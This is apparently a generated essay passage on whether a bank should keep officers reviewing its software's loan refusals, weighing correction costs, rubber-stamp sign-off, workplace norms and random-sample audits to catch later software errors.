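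If reviewers correct 2 in every 100 refusals and make no new mistakes, they put right 20 decisions in the same 250 hours, at a cost of £375 each. That seems cheap when the applicant would otherwise lose a home, but perhaps expensive for a £200 loan. Officers with a moral conviction think applicants also value a person's attention for its own sake, and they may be right. The bank should ask applicants, since some would prefer an instant answer.

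Before the bank decides whether to keep sign-off, it needs to know whether reading the files is useless or officers have just stopped doing it. If 70 of 100 officers click "confirm" without opening the file, review will appear to correct very little. That is a reason to abolish signing without reading, but it is little evidence of what careful reading would achieve. The bank could learn much more by planting known errors in files and giving a few officers time to read them properly.

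The bank can end a useless review that survives as a social norm only by changing what officers expect of each other. Accuracy figures alone may not be enough, because an officer can accept them and still fear her colleagues' disapproval. If an anonymous survey shows that most officers no longer think anyone ought to read the files, the bank can publish that result with the accuracy figures and set a date for everyone to stop the reviews. Officers who read the files because they believe they should may still object, and the bank should tell them what applicants will get instead.

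The 100-officer example gives some reason for caution, since a practice that collapses after one rumour may be hard to restore. It favours ending review in one branch first and continuing to read a small random sample, though it doesn't justify keeping every useless check forever. Reading 50 of every 1,000 refusals takes the bank twelve and a half hours. If the software later gets worse and 5 percent of its refusals are wrong, the sample has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them, and an officer who still knows how to read a file could notice it.
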